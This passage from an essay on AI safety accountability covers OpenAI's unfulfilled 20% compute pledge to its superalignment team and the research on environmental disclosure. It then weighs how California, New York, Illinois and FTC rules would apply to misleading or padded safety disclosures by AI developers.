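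Ten months later, the team no longer existed. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never received anything close to the promised amount. It got a much smaller share of the company's quarterly budget, and leaders routinely rejected its requests for extra GPUs. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. By then, Leike had resigned and written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Five of the sources said the problem got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, while another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

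One of Kahn's sources added that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute in the fourth year. If OpenAI's annual compute doubled every year from its 2023 level, its total over four years would be 15 times the 2023 amount. A fifth of the 2023 amount every year would come to 5.3% of that total, and 5% of the 2023 amount every year would come to 1.3%. Yet the South China Morning Post described the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's compute power, which is probably how most readers understood it.

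Under the back-loaded reading, OpenAI couldn't have broken the promise in the first year. OpenAI also said in the announcement that it expected "many teams" to contribute, including by bringing new methods into deployment. When it dissolved the team, it folded the work into its broader research (Goldman 2024, citing Bloomberg). The total was defined so loosely that OpenAI could in principle have counted the compute of any of those other groups towards the 20% without falsifying anything.

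The episode weakens the costly-signal defence because OpenAI's July 2023 pledge brought it publicity and a recruiting pitch to machine learning researchers before it had spent anything. Only audited past spending would be costly in the sense the argument needs. But the episode also supports the defence, because compute share would have been a good measure of the work's priority. If OpenAI had been obliged to publish the team's actual share each quarter, outsiders would have learned in 2023 that the priority was lower than the announcement implied.

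The compute share would still have been a poor measure of the work's effect. The team published one substantial paper, in December 2023, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, and a source told Kahn that the compute shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas. Nobody knows whether those ideas would have worked with the full 20%.

Compute share is a poor basis for a bet because it depends on insiders to catch cheating. At OpenAI, only insiders could tell that the compute was missing, and they took a risk by talking. Departing employees had to sign agreements that allowed the company to take back their equity if they criticised it. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced the clause and was changing the paperwork.

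### What companies disclose about pollution

Accounting researchers have spent decades on the similar problem of whether companies that write more about the environment pollute less. One theory predicts that clean companies will write more to show off good results, while another predicts that dirty companies will write more to calm critics.

Dennis Patten's *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (2002) supports the second theory. Patten compared the environmental disclosures in 131 American companies' annual reports with their toxic releases, adjusted for company size. Companies with higher releases disclosed more, so ranking them by how much they disclosed would have tended to put the worse polluters on top.

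By contrast, Clarkson, Li and colleagues found in *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (2008) that companies with better environmental performance disclosed more. They studied voluntary environmental reports and similar disclosures from 191 companies in the five most polluting American industries. Their scoring gave most of its points to specific, checkable items that a poor performer would find hard to imitate, such as emissions data, and few to general statements of commitment.

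The scoring plausibly explains part of the disagreement, though the studies also differ in their years, samples and documents. Scoring also matters for system cards, because a page count treats a recall figure and a paragraph about the company's values as equal. A checklist with items for the recall, the false-positive rate and the routes covered would be closer to what Clarkson and colleagues used.

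Both studies relied on the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories must report their releases. Because companies had to file this data separately, the researchers could compare their words with their performance. AI developers file nothing comparable about attacks that get past their safeguards, so nobody can run Patten's test on system cards until they do.

### What the law reaches

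Several American laws now prohibit false statements about AI safety. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, forbids developers of the largest models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and in good faith are exempt. Lawmakers added this exemption during drafting and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis of the bill. The penalty applies per violation under *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025).

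The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same prohibition and exception, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has a similar ban and good-faith exemption, according to WSGR Data Advisor. These laws count a developer as large once its annual revenue passes $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

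The bans clearly cover a developer that claims to have a probe that doesn't exist or knowingly reports a false recall figure for its biological classifiers. Their coverage of cyber misuse is less clear. New York's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological weapons, but it includes cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Much of a cyber probe's work is screening for people who ask for exploits, and a false statement about that work might fall outside the state's ban.

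Honest mistakes, such as Anthropic's failure to consider its contractor platforms in the February 2026 Risk Report, are probably safe, though a court would still have to decide whether failing to check was reasonable.

The bans on false or misleading statements are much harder to apply to padding, because sixteen pages of accurate charts contain no false statement. "Misleading" is broader than "false", so a state attorney general could argue that a developer misled the public by listing ten near-identical probes as ten safeguards. The list would have to be material, and the developer would escape liability if it had written the list in good faith and the claim was reasonable under the circumstances. Neither California nor New York limits the length of a report or regulates its emphasis, and both let developers put the required information inside a system card of any size. New York asks for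 frameworks that describe safeguards "in detail", which if anything encourages length. The bans may even favour padding slightly, since a developer is less likely to make a false statement by writing a page of generalities than by publishing a precise miss rate.

Both states let developers redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that does this must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. But it doesn't have to disclose that it never wrote about a subject.

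A pledge like OpenAI's would be easier to enforce today if the company put it in its safety framework, because failing to follow the framework is itself a violation in both states. In a blog post, the same pledge would be subject only to the ban on misleading statements, and it would be hard to prove false because "20%" could mean four different things.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in general, not only against statements about catastrophic risk. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, leaving out a fact can be deceptive if the omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. This policy comes closer to covering selective emphasis than the state bans do. But few consumers read system cards, so few could be misled by how many pages a card gives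 to a probe. A business that chose a model for its safeguards would have a better case that it was misled.

Illinois will instead require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, as *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety, and examines the developer's compliance with the act and its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report with a summary. If a developer's framework promised a biological screen on all traffic, a good auditor might send test prompts through every route and find the one where the screen was off. The auditor could also catch a probe that never escalates. But Levi and colleagues describe the auditor's task as reporting whether the developer substantially complied and explaining any deviations, so a developer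 could pass even if its system card gave 20 pages to research on model internals and half a page to the filter that blocks attacks.
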